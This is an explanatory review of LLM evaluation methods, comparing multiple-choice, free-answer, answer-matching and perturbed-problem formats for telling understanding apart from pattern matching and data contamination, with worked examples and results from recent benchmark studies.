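# Whether reasoning-based evaluation formats separate understanding from pattern matching in language models

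## The question, the test formats and what counts as evidence

Large language models are programs that learn to predict what comes next in text by training on large collections of it. They answer questions by producing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers use benchmarks, which are sets of test items with a rule for scoring the answers, to compare models. A high score can come from understanding or from pattern matching. As a working definition, understanding is having a method or concept that gives right answers across all the cases it covers, including unfamiliar ones. Pattern matching is producing an answer because it resembles material in the training data, which fails when the resemblance is misleading.

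Multiple-choice tests are often distrusted because a model can pick the right option for the wrong reason. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 40.0% used multiple choice in part and 18.5% exclusively. Exact matching, which compares the answer with a key, was at least part of the scoring in 81.3%. Many researchers would rather have models explain their answers, write proofs or solve multi-step problems, and grade the reasoning as well as the result. Whether these formats separate understanding from pattern matching depends on what results a tester would expect from each.

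### One item in four formats

*Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) compares the first three formats below using a school science question. The lamp problem uses the same concept in a calculation.

| Format | What the model receives | What a good response contains |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | "Heat, light, and sound are all different forms of what?" with the options fuel, energy, matter, electricity | The letter B |
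| Free answer | The question without the options | "Energy" |
| Answer with a rationale | The question, the options and a request to justify the choice | The letter B and a sound explanation |
| Multi-step problem | A 60-watt lamp runs for ten minutes, turning 5% of its electrical energy into light and the rest into heat. How much heat does it give off? | 60 × 600 = 36,000 joules; 95% of that is 34,200 joules |

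Blind guessing gets a quarter of four-option items right. A model can do better by using shortcuts, which are features of a test item that point to the right answer without the ability the item is meant to test. Here "forms of energy" is a stock phrase in school textbooks, so a model could pick option B from familiarity alone. On some benchmarks, models beat guessing when they see only the options. Removing the options removes any clues in them, but the stock phrase remains.

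A rationale is an explanation, rule or proof that the model must give as part of its answer. Balepur and colleagues construct a multiple-choice example in which the model wrongly picks "fuel" but correctly calls heat, light and sound forms of energy in its justification. A marker who looks only at the chosen letter gives no credit, but one who reads the rationale can see that the model had the relevant fact. Reading the rationale also lets the marker notice when a model justifies a correct choice poorly. Balepur and colleagues concede that the format still needs a measure of what makes an explanation good.

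In the lamp example, final-answer scoring marks only the answer of 34,200 joules, not the steps that led to it. Step-level grading marks each step or identifies the first wrong one. The grader can be a human expert, a checking program or a model grader, which is a language model that marks another model's response.

Rationales are easy to confuse with reasoning traces. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer, and a reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long one. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual training, in which the model produces a trace and an answer, a program checks the answer, and an update makes outputs with right answers more likely. This doesn't guarantee that the trace is correct. OpenAI's o1 hides its trace and sometimes shows a tidied summary, while DeepSeek's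 R1 shows its whole trace. Someone who grades o1's summary is therefore grading an account written after the fact, which may leave out the steps of interest.

### What understanding might mean

Someone who asks whether a model understands energy may only want to know whether it answers correctly in unfamiliar cases. This sense of understanding is the easiest to test because it concerns only behaviour. In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) defines part of it mathematically. Here $\kappa(\cdot \mid x)$ denotes the probabilities a model assigns to possible continuations of a text $x$, and $t$ is any change to the text that preserves its logic. The model is approximately invariant if the distance between $\kappa(\cdot \mid x)$ and $\kappa(\cdot \mid t(x))$ stays below a small $\epsilon$ for every such $t$. A model that solves the lamp problem but fails when the problem's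 sentences are reordered has a large $\epsilon$. Højer doubts that even a small $\epsilon$ would amount to reasoning, because it might show only that the learned regularities are stable.

Others want to know whether the model uses the intended concept. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) recalls Clever Hans, a horse in the 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues his owner gave unconsciously. Hans could have answered sums he had never heard before, as long as his owner was there and knew the answer, so testing him on new sums would not have revealed the problem. To find out which concept is being used, a tester has to separate the intended concept from the cue that can replace it, in this case by sending the owner out of the room.

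The most demanding sense of understanding concerns the model's internal mechanism. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) contrast two extremes. One is the philosopher Ned Block's "Blockhead", an imaginary machine that succeeds without understanding by looking up its replies in an enormous memorised table. The other is a network that has found a compact internal circuit connecting many facts through one principle. Part of their evidence is grokking, in which a network abruptly becomes accurate on new examples long after it has memorised its training examples, usually while its internal complexity falls. They also find that such circuits coexist with shallow heuristics in the same model, so it makes little sense to ask whether the model as a whole understands, because the answer may differ from task to task.

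The working definition requires a general method, whether or not people use the same one. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, defend this choice with the example of addition. A general algorithm counts as competence even if no human adds that way, but a table of memorised sums does not, because it is no help with a new sum. Written tests show directly how a model answers unfamiliar cases, but its concepts and mechanisms can only be inferred from those answers.

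### Performance and competence

Inferring competence from performance can go wrong in both directions. Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, while a student who knows the material but panics performs badly despite having it. They complain that researchers mostly question whether language models' good scores show competence, but accept bad scores as evidence that it is missing.

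An extra demand in a task can hide a model's competence. Millière and Rathkopf cite experiments by Hu and Frank, who tested grammar in two ways. They asked models which sentence was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and they also compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gave better results, presumably because it did not require the model to make an explicit judgement about grammar. Interference can also hide competence. A small network can contain a working circuit for modular addition while leftover memorised answers still cause errors in its output.

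A limit on response length can do the same, which matters a good deal for formats that call for long answers. In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, Yang and Hou (2026) gave models at most 2,048 tokens per response on the mathematics benchmark MATH. Of 450 responses by Qwen models, 49 were cut off before a final answer, as were 5 of 300 by DeepSeek models. When the DeepSeek models had 8,192 tokens for the same questions, none of their responses were cut off this way. A plain accuracy score counts the truncated responses as mathematical errors.

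*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) states the general rule that a failure shows a capacity is missing only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with having it. Millière and Rathkopf recount a dispute over letter puzzles that shows how hard this rule is to apply. Webb and colleagues found that models matched average human performance on analogies such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, saw performance fall, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to draw analogies. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do poorly without a tool. The reply is fair, but it commits them to predicting that the drop will shrink once the model can count. Without such a prediction, an appeal to hidden competence could excuse any failure.

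### The case for marking the reasoning

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026), a guide for researchers, gives the fullest recent argument for reasoning-based testing. It starts from three ways of reaching a right answer.

- Memorization is near-exact retrieval of a token sequence from the training data. Their example is a question that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Someone who has never come across the term "appeal to ignorance" cannot work it out.
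- Comprehension is association between tokens that survives paraphrase. Sammy wants to go where the people are, and the link between "people" and "populated areas" is enough to choose the option. This is a much weaker thing than comprehension in ordinary speech.
- Reasoning is a search for a connection between the concepts in the question and those in the answer, by way of intermediate concepts. In their example, a study finds that a special programme helped children aged 3 to 5, someone infers that it would help all children, and the model must find the flaw. The answer is that many of the children studied had already received some other education.

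Whether a test item calls on understanding or pattern matching depends partly on what the model was trained on. Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in the training data, can turn a reasoning item into a memory test. Nwadike and colleagues extend this concern to whole types of problem. A model may have to reason through a school word problem if it has seen only three others, but may complete it by pattern matching if it has seen 10,000.

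They describe search as a chain of states. From the input $x$ the model computes $s_1 = f_1(x)$, then $s_2 = f_2(s_1)$, and so on, stopping at the first step $k$ where $s_k$ passes a test $H(x, s_k)$. Both the next operation and the stopping point depend on the results so far. The transformer, the network design behind most current language models, sends its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. This forward pass has the same depth for easy and hard problems, so it cannot keep going until the search succeeds. A model that writes out its steps can continue the search beyond a single pass, because it can read its own intermediate results and compute further from them.

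The mathematics behind the argument is largely due to Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, and to earlier work on which they build. A transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those within reach of circuits whose depth does not grow with the input. If standard conjectures in complexity theory hold, that rules out deciding in general whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links. How much written steps add depends on their number:

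- A number that grows with the logarithm of the input length adds little.
- A number proportional to the input length lets the transformer simulate any finite-state machine, a device that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads.
- A polynomial number of steps gives exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

The positive results assume a slightly idealised transformer. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) also reports experiments in which writing out intermediate steps greatly improved accuracy on tasks such as repeated squaring, with the largest gains in shallow networks.

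These theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, whereas test items have a fixed and usually modest size. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated that one pass of Google's Gemma 3 27B involves at most 11,662 basic operations in sequence. The model may use its depth far less effectively than this bound allows, but the theory does not rule out solving the lamp problem in a single pass. In practice, the written steps do seem to matter. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* attributes most gains in capability since GPT-4 to reasoning that models write out, rather than to more reasoning within one pass. The fixed-depth argument is therefore a good reason to let models write out their reasoning, but a weaker reason to believe that the written steps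 produced the answer to a particular item.

Nwadike and colleagues accept this gap and propose measuring two properties of the trace. Validity is whether the written steps are correct and support the answer. Faithfulness is whether they reflect how the model reached it. For validity they propose two scores. The step validity rate averages the share of correct steps in each solution, and the verified solution rate counts only solutions in which every step is correct. A ten-step solution with one bad step contributes 0.9 to the first and nothing to the second. For faithfulness they suggest altering a step and checking whether the answer changes. If someone changes the lamp's 36,000 joules to 30,000 in the trace, a model that relies on that line should finish with 28,500. They rank claims about reasoning by how far the evaluation has tested the process, so a claim based only on a displayed trace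 ranks low.

Nwadike and colleagues' definition of reasoning as multistep search is open to dispute. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) draws on psychometrics, which defines reasoning by a pattern across many tasks and by its relations to other abilities, such as working memory. Multistep search is one of those tasks, along with continuing sequences and judging syllogisms. Højer finds the definitions in the field so unclear that "inference" would be a better word. Nwadike and colleagues also classify test items inconsistently, naming the benchmark ReClor as a source of reasoning problems but using a ReClor item to illustrate comprehension. They class grokking as a special case of comprehension that falls short of reasoning, while Beckmann and Queloz treat it as a sign that a network can come to grasp a principle.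 A model could then understand something without any search, or search at length using concepts it has partly wrong. The call to check traces still holds, since a false step is false under any definition of reasoning, but evidence of search is not enough to establish understanding.

### How much a pass proves

A test format can separate understanding from a shortcut only if they lead to different scores. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that a model understands, rather than uses the shortcut, by the chance of passing with understanding divided by the chance of passing with the shortcut. Suppose a tester starts with even odds. If a model that understands passes 90% of the time and one that uses the shortcut passes 80% of the time, a pass raises the probability of understanding from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. If a model that uses the shortcut passes only 10% of the time,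 a pass raises that probability to 90%.

| Understanding passes | Shortcut passes | Probability of understanding after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 50% | 10% | 83% | 36% |

In the last row, an obstacle such as a tight token limit makes a model with the right method fail half the time. A pass is still good evidence of understanding, but a failure is now much weaker evidence against it.

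It takes many weak test items to provide as much evidence of understanding as one strong item. If a model that understands passes each weak item 90% of the time and a model that matches patterns passes 80% of the time, 19 passes in a row provide about as much evidence as a single pass on an item where those rates are 90% and 10%. This holds only if the items are independent. When the same shortcut works on every item in the benchmark, they are not independent, and the nineteenth pass may add almost nothing to the first.

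Asking for reasoning is therefore useful as evidence to the extent that it lowers the pass rate of models using the shortcut more than that of models that understand. It may hardly do so for the question about heat, light and sound, because the explanation is as common in textbooks as the answer. Out-of-distribution items, which differ from the training examples in a stated respect such as needing more steps, are more promising. Nobody knows the two pass rates in advance. A tester can estimate the shortcut's rate from items on which the shortcut gives a wrong answer, and can look for hidden obstacles by varying the token limit or the answer format without changing the problem.

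## Multiple-choice questions answered without the question

A simple way to look for shortcuts in a multiple-choice benchmark is to hide the questions and see whether a model still beats guessing. Researchers call this a choices-only test.

### Training a model on the options alone

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict the right option from the list of options alone, rather than only prompting an existing model. They used Qwen3-4B, a small language model with four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). If a benchmark came with separate training questions, they trained on the options from those. Otherwise they trained on half of the test items and measured accuracy on the other half.

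| Benchmark | Options | Guessing | Accuracy from options alone | Beyond guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 4 | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder successor) | 10 | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10 | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10 | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
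| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 4 | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag (a cleaned-up HellaSwag) | 4 | 25% | 93% | 91% |

The last column adjusts accuracy for guessing so that the benchmarks can be compared. Assuming the model either spots the right option from a cue or guesses blindly, an accuracy of $a$ with a guessing rate of $c$ means it spotted a share $(a - c)/(1 - c)$ of the answers. For MMLU, that is 0.14 / 0.75, or 19%.

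A right answer on GoldenSwag is almost no evidence of understanding. If a model that understands the passages gets 95% of items right, and one that reads only the options gets 93%, a right answer raises the probability that a model understands the passages from 50% to about 50.5%. A right answer on MMLU is still some evidence of understanding.

Some of the cues are easy to see. In an MMLU-Pro question about which cell components bacteria lack, the correct option lists six structures, many more than any other option. In another question, about the total change in entropy when a gas expands, nine options have the unit J/K, and the tenth, correct option is 0 without a unit.

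The accuracies are lower bounds on the best possible accuracy, because a different classifier might find cues that this one missed. With two options, the best possible accuracy is $(1 + TV)/2$, where $TV$, the total variation distance, measures how far the items with the right option first differ statistically from those with it second, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (perfectly separable). Ignoring sampling error, 83% accuracy on TruthfulQA v2 means that $TV$ is at least 0.66. A less capable model can find much of this separation. DeBERTa, an older text classifier with about 500 million parameters, did about as well on TruthfulQA v2, MMLU and HellaSwag, although it could not learn the ten-option benchmarks.

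### Repairs that made the shortcuts worse

TruthfulQA v2 has two options per question instead of four, because a solver could often find the answer in the first version by picking the odd one out. The trained model still reached 83% on v2. GoldenSwag is a selection of HellaSwag items meant to be harder to answer by prompting a model with the options alone. It was harder for prompted models, but a trained classifier did better on it than on the original HellaSwag.

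MMLU-Pro increased the number of options per question from four to ten, using GPT-4 Turbo to write the extra wrong ones. This cut the guessing rate from 25% to 10%, but choices-only accuracy rose slightly, from 39% to 41%. The likely reason is that a model wrote most of the wrong options and none of the right ones, so the two differ in style. A classifier that recognised all six additions could discard them and still reach about 39% from the older cues in the original four. However, MMLU-Pro also changed many of the questions, and Chandak and colleagues did not isolate the cue their classifier used. They got 61% choices-only accuracy on an imitation of MMLU made with YourBench, a tool that has a language model write the questions and all the options.

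Machine-written options can also hurt a model that understands the question. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) audited multiple-choice benchmarks in *BenchMarker*, using a 19-rule rubric that educators use for exam questions. They found that some of MMLU-Pro's added options are implausible, which makes them easy to discard, and that others are correct, so a model can be marked wrong for choosing a right answer.

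### Why choosing is easier than producing an answer

A question might ask for the smallest prime factor of 8,633 and offer 73, 79, 83 and 89 as options. A solver needs at most three divisions, because if the first three options fail, the last must be right. Without the options, a solver trying each prime in order would need 24 divisions to reach 89.

Chandak and colleagues put this in general terms by comparing three tasks: choosing the right answer from a list guaranteed to contain it, verifying whether a single proposed answer is right, and generating a right answer from the question alone. A solver that can verify can also choose, by checking each option in turn, but one that can only choose depends on the guarantee and cannot reject a wrong answer presented alone. When a question has one right answer, a solver that can generate it can also verify a proposal by comparing the two, while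 one that can only verify might have to try a huge number of candidates before finding the right one.

Producing an answer can be easier than checking one when a question has many right answers. For example, it is easy to draw two networks with different structures by giving one more links than the other, but much harder to establish whether two large networks supplied by someone else differ. Most exam questions have a single right answer, though, and on these models do much better with multiple choice than when they have to write the answer. On MMLU-Pro and MATH, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters looked close to perfect under multiple choice, while models with 32 billion got only around 60% when they had to write the answer.

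### Answer matching

As a remedy, Chandak and colleagues propose removing the answer options and having a second model compare the tested model's response with the answer key.

1. Keep only questions that are specific enough to answer without options and that have one right answer. "Which of the following is true?" has to go.
2. Give the model under test the question alone. It can reason at any length, but it must mark off its final answer.
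3. Give the matcher, a second language model, the question, the reference answer and the final answer.
4. Tell the matcher to decide only whether the two answers agree, without judging whether either is correct. The response must contain everything in the reference answer. It can be more specific ("Labrador" for "dog"), and numbers must agree to within 1%.

For the school question about heat, light and sound, the reference answer is "energy". A matcher should accept "they are all forms of energy" and reject "things you can sense". It can do this without any knowledge of physics, unlike the more common kind of model grader, which is given no reference answer and has to work out whether the response is right.

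The first step removes many questions. Of 800 MMLU-Pro questions that had already passed an automatic filter, 493 remained after human review, and of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, 126 remained. Law, history and psychology lost the most, so the free-answer version of a benchmark has a larger share of science questions than the original.

Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice. Models write longer responses when they are given options, because they usually solve the problem first and then, if their answer is not listed, start again or go through the options one by one.

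### Scott's pi, and how well each method agrees with the truth

To compare methods, Chandak and colleagues asked how often each gives the same verdict as a trusted grader on the same items. Plain percentage agreement is misleading here. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly, a grader that marks everything correct agrees with the truth 70% of the time and has learned nothing. Scott's pi corrects for this:

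$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2 + \left(1 - \frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement, $p$ and $q$ are the shares of responses that the two graders mark correct, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance if both marked responses correct at the average of their two rates. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The grader that marks everything correct scores −0.18.

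Take 100 questions put to one model both with options and without, with these invented results:

| | Free answer right | Free answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the right option | 45 | 30 |
| Picks a wrong option | 5 | 20 |

The two formats agree on 45 + 20 = 65 of the 100 questions, so $P_o$ is 0.65. The model is right 50% of the time without options and 75% with them, an average of 0.625, so $P_e$ = 0.625² + 0.375² = 0.531. That gives $\pi$ = (0.65 − 0.531) / (1 − 0.531), or about 0.25, which is about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

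Real multiple-choice scores do about this badly. Chandak and colleagues evaluated Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest level of MATH, where a program can check free-form answers by rule, and found the following agreement with the program's verdicts.

| Method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| Picking the option to which the model gives the highest probability, with no options shown | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
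| Judging each option true or false on its own | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek v3 (671 billion parameters) as a judge without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters as a matcher | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 as a matcher | 0.98 |

About 85% of the disagreements under multiple choice were false positives, where the model picked the right option but could not produce the answer. The true-or-false method put the model's accuracy at about 50%, almost the same as the matcher's 52%, but it often credited different questions. Similar averages therefore don't show that two methods agree on individual questions. Giving DeepSeek v3 a reference answer raised its score from 0.72 to 0.98.

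MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond have answers in ordinary language, so two of the researchers graded responses by hand. The best matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Judges without a reference answer did worse, mostly because they accepted wrong responses.

### Do the rankings change?

Multiple-choice tests inflate some models' scores more than others, which affects how the models rank. Chandak and colleagues ranked 17 models by their multiple-choice answers and again by their written answers, and found significant changes. When the models had to write their answers, Gemma 3 27B and a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, as did WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout on GPQA Diamond. Some small commercial models rose, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Chandak and colleagues suggest that these models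 rose because they had been tuned for conversation.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports the opposite. Six models answered one day's news questions in both formats, giving 850 pairs of responses. Accuracy was 86.9% with options and 70 to 71% without them, depending on which of three models graded the answers, but the six models ranked in the same order in both formats. The two results are compatible because six models with well-spaced scores can all lose 16 points without changing places, while 17 models include many near-ties that a small difference in format can reverse.

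The fall is even larger on medical exams. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested 14 models in *From Small to Large*, and mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when they withheld the options. The two models specialised for medicine, MedGemma 4B and 27B, lost the most, so their training may have helped them recognise a diagnosis more than produce one. Some of the 31-point fall probably comes from questions that don't make sense without their options. Nananukul and Kejriwal used all 2,576 questions from three of their benchmarks, whereas Chandak and colleagues had to discard a large share of theirs as unanswerable or ambiguous without options.

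### What answer matching leaves unseen

A matcher checks only the final answer, so a partly correct solution gets the same mark as one that shows no understanding. On the entropy question, Gemma 3 27B calculated 2.89 J/K without options. With options it calculated 2.88, which wasn't listed, and picked the nearest value, 3.2. Both answers were marked wrong. The written steps show that it correctly calculated the entropy gained by the gas but left out the equal loss from the surroundings, which makes the total change zero in a reversible expansion.

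The opposite error is worse when the goal is to detect pattern matching. Physics textbooks repeatedly state that the total entropy change of a reversible process is zero. A model that has learned to associate "reversible" with "zero" can write 0 without understanding why, and the matcher will accept it. As with "forms of energy", removing the options doesn't prevent a model from answering with a stock phrase.

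Matching also has narrower limits. Because a response may contain more than the reference answer, a model could list several answers and the matcher might accept the list. Chandak and colleagues did not test this. Matching is also unsuited to tasks with many good answers, such as translations or proofs, which need a grader that can judge the work itself.

### Replacing the right answer with "none of the others"

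*None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) keeps the other options but replaces the correct one, which a model might have memorised, with "None of the other answers". This then becomes the correct answer. The options for the school question would be "fuel", "none of the other answers", "matter" and "electricity". A model that had memorised a link between "heat, light and sound" and "energy" would no longer find "energy" among the options, so it would have to rule out the other three.

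They tried this on 13,346 MMLU questions and on 950 from UNED-Access 2024, an unpublished set of Spanish university entrance questions. Accuracy fell by an average of 57% on MMLU and 50% on the unpublished set. These are relative losses, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.40 counts as 50%. The table gives some of the English MMLU results.

| Model | Original | "None of the others" | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
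| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 0.72 | 0.60 | 17% |
| o3-mini | 0.89 | 0.65 | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.58 | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.86 | 0.40 | 53% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.78 | 0.30 | 62% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.66 | 0.09 | 86% |

The journal version, which the team summarises in *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (2026), reports losses of 10% to 93% across 16 models. Models trained for reasoning lost much less than the rest, and model size did not predict the size of the loss well. The larger loss on public questions suggests some contamination. In the preprint, the team had also interpreted differences between original and translated questions as a sign of memorised answers, but those differences are minimal in the journal version.

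Memorisation does not explain the whole loss. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 9%, far below the 25% expected from blind guessing. Ignorance alone can't explain a score that low, so the model must be avoiding the new option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that this happens because exams often include "none of the others" but it is seldom the answer, so a model trained on exams learns to avoid it. That habit is a kind of pattern matching, but it can also hide knowledge the model has.

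Replacing the right answer with "none of the others" also makes a question harder for a solver who has memorised nothing. Suppose a model can recognise the right answer, which is enough for the original question, and rejects any given wrong answer 90% of the time. On the altered question it has to reject three wrong answers, and if its errors are independent it succeeds only 0.9³, or 73%, of the time. Chandak and colleagues class such variants as verification for this reason. A high score after the replacement is therefore good evidence that a model can check each option, but a low score has at least three possible explanations: memorisation of the original answer, errors in rejecting the other options, or an aversion to the phrase "none of the others". Including the phrase as a wrong option on some questions would help to tell these apart, since a model with a simple aversion to it would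 do well on those.

### What models do with only the options

Choices-only results don't establish how a capable model gets its answers, even though they look damning. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 models on 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks, with and without the question, and told them to use any strategy necessary. With only the options, all the models did better than guessing, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

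The reasoning traces might show whether this success came from superficial cues. Balepur and colleagues sorted 180 ARC traces from three models by strategy. In some, the model relied on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out options that were false whatever the question, noticed what several options had in common, or tried to work out the missing question and answer it. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the real one in meaning 83% of the time if it then picked the right option, and 9% of the time if it picked a wrong one. On MMLU the figures were 77% and 13%.

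A model that sees only the options "Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine, soda can" needs knowledge of materials to infer that the question is about recycling, and that knowledge is roughly what the question was meant to test. The *BenchMarker* toolkit therefore flags a shortcut only when models find the right option but guess the wrong question. By that rule, it would flag an item from the ARC study that asks what could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro, seeing only the options, picked the engine because it was the only one that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model incorrectly chose the glass bottle.

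A model that reconstructs a question from its answer options may be remembering it from training. Nananukul and Kejriwal had models do this with medical questions and treated success as a sign, though not proof, of memorisation. The strongest models reconstructed about one in four. Balepur and colleagues interpreted much the same behaviour as reasoning. Two findings support this interpretation, at least in part. None of the guessed questions in their study matched the original word for word, and the models in the medical study stayed accurate on the questions they could not reconstruct. Neither finding rules out a vaguer memory of the questions. Giving models only the choices for questions written after their training ended would be a better test.

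The traces are also only indirect evidence of what the models did. They passed three checks, including one in which GPT-5 predicted a model's choice from its trace more than 90% of the time, but Balepur and colleagues treat them only as "soft evidence".

Their study and the one by Chandak and colleagues measure different things. Training a small classifier on thousands of option lists can show that a benchmark contains usable cues, but not that another model uses them. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that a model given the question may ignore the cues altogether. Their figures offer some support for this, since Qwen3-4B got 41% on MMLU-Pro after training on the options but 23% when they prompted it without that training. The trained accuracy is best taken as a measure of how much the cues could inflate a score. Finding out whether they did so for a given model requires a further test,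 such as moving the cue to a wrong option and checking whether the model picks that option.

### How the two formats compare in people

Educators have debated multiple choice for a century, and their evidence is more favorable to it. Hift (2014), in *Should essays and other "open-ended"-type questions retain a place*, cites a 2003 meta-analysis by Rodriguez that pooled correlations between people's scores on multiple-choice and open-ended questions. The average correlation was 0.92 when both versions used the same question wording and 0.85 when they did not. Hift concludes that the formats measure essentially the same thing in medicine, the sciences and mathematics, and that medical schools should consider dropping essays from their final exams.

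Breuer, Scherndl and Ortner (2023), in *Effects of response format on achievement and aptitude assessment results*, later pooled 102 studies and found a correlation of 0.67. They give the same figure for Rodriguez's data before correction. The higher numbers are corrected for measurement error, which weakens any correlation between two tests. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. A test's reliability is roughly how well its scores agree with scores from a repeat of the test. With reliabilities of 0.85 and 0.65, for example, an observed 0.67 becomes 0.67 / √(0.85 × 0.65), or 0.90.

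People also score higher when they are given answer options, by about 0.65 of a standard deviation. Breuer and colleagues found that the size of this gap had almost no relation to how strongly scores with and without options correlated (−0.03). For language models, a 31-point fall on medical exams is likewise weak evidence of whether the two formats would rank the models differently.

Rodriguez's 0.92 describes how total scores line up across many test-takers, while the 0.26 that Chandak and colleagues found on MATH describes whether one model gets the same individual questions right in both formats. The two figures therefore don't show that multiple choice works for people and fails for models, because a format can rank test-takers well and still be wrong about many single answers. The closest match to the human research is a comparison of how the two formats rank models, and the evidence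 on that is mixed.

There is still a reason to expect multiple-choice tests to reveal less about models than about students. Among students, knowing the subject and scoring well usually go together, because hardly anyone could memorise the statistical patterns of a whole question bank without learning the subject. Chandak and colleagues trained a model that learned such patterns without learning the subject. Hift also claims that nobody could recognise the answer to a well-made clinical question without working through the case. A choices-only test can check this claim, and the medical models' one in four suggests that it is not always true.

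In people, how closely multiple-choice scores agree with open-answer scores depends on how much writing the open format requires. Breuer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.80 between multiple choice and short written answers, but only 0.46 between multiple choice and essays. Essays may draw on abilities that multiple-choice questions do not test. They are also hard to mark consistently. In one medical final that Hift describes, examiners marking the same scripts differed significantly on half of the questions, even with a detailed marking scheme. Hift concedes that open answers can show a student's intermediate steps, which helps a teacher diagnose what went wrong.

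## Multi-step problems with changed numbers, added clauses or more steps

Researchers test whether a solver understands a method by changing a problem's numbers, adding an irrelevant fact or adding a few more steps of the same kind, then looking for a fall in accuracy. These changes leave the method the same, so a solver who knows it can still solve the problem, but one who relies on a remembered answer or a resemblance to familiar problems often can't.

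*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) includes a problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, for a total of 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. If he picks $x$ on Friday and $y$ on Saturday, the total is $3x + y$. When a model gets an altered version wrong, its answer can help explain why.

| Change | Right answer | Wrong answer | Likely reason |
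|---|---|---|---|
| Oliver picks 30 on Friday and 50 on Saturday | 140 | 190 | The model recalled the original answer |
| Five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average | 190 | 185 | The model subtracted because the text offered a number |
| On Monday he picks half of Saturday's number | 219 | 209 | The model slipped in the addition |

Only the second row comes from an actual test, in which OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both answered 185. All these errors lower an accuracy score equally, although they have little in common.

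### New numbers

GSM8K is a popular set of more than 8,000 school word problems that need only the four arithmetic operations. Its test questions are public, so copies can easily get into training data. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with GSM1k, a private set that matches GSM8K in style and difficulty. A model that does worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K has probably learned particulars of GSM8K that don't carry over to new questions.

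Mathematics competitions set new questions every year. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Thinking* that people scored higher on the 2025 AIME, an American school competition, than on the 2024 one, while models scored lower. This suggests that some of the 2024 problems were in the models' training data.

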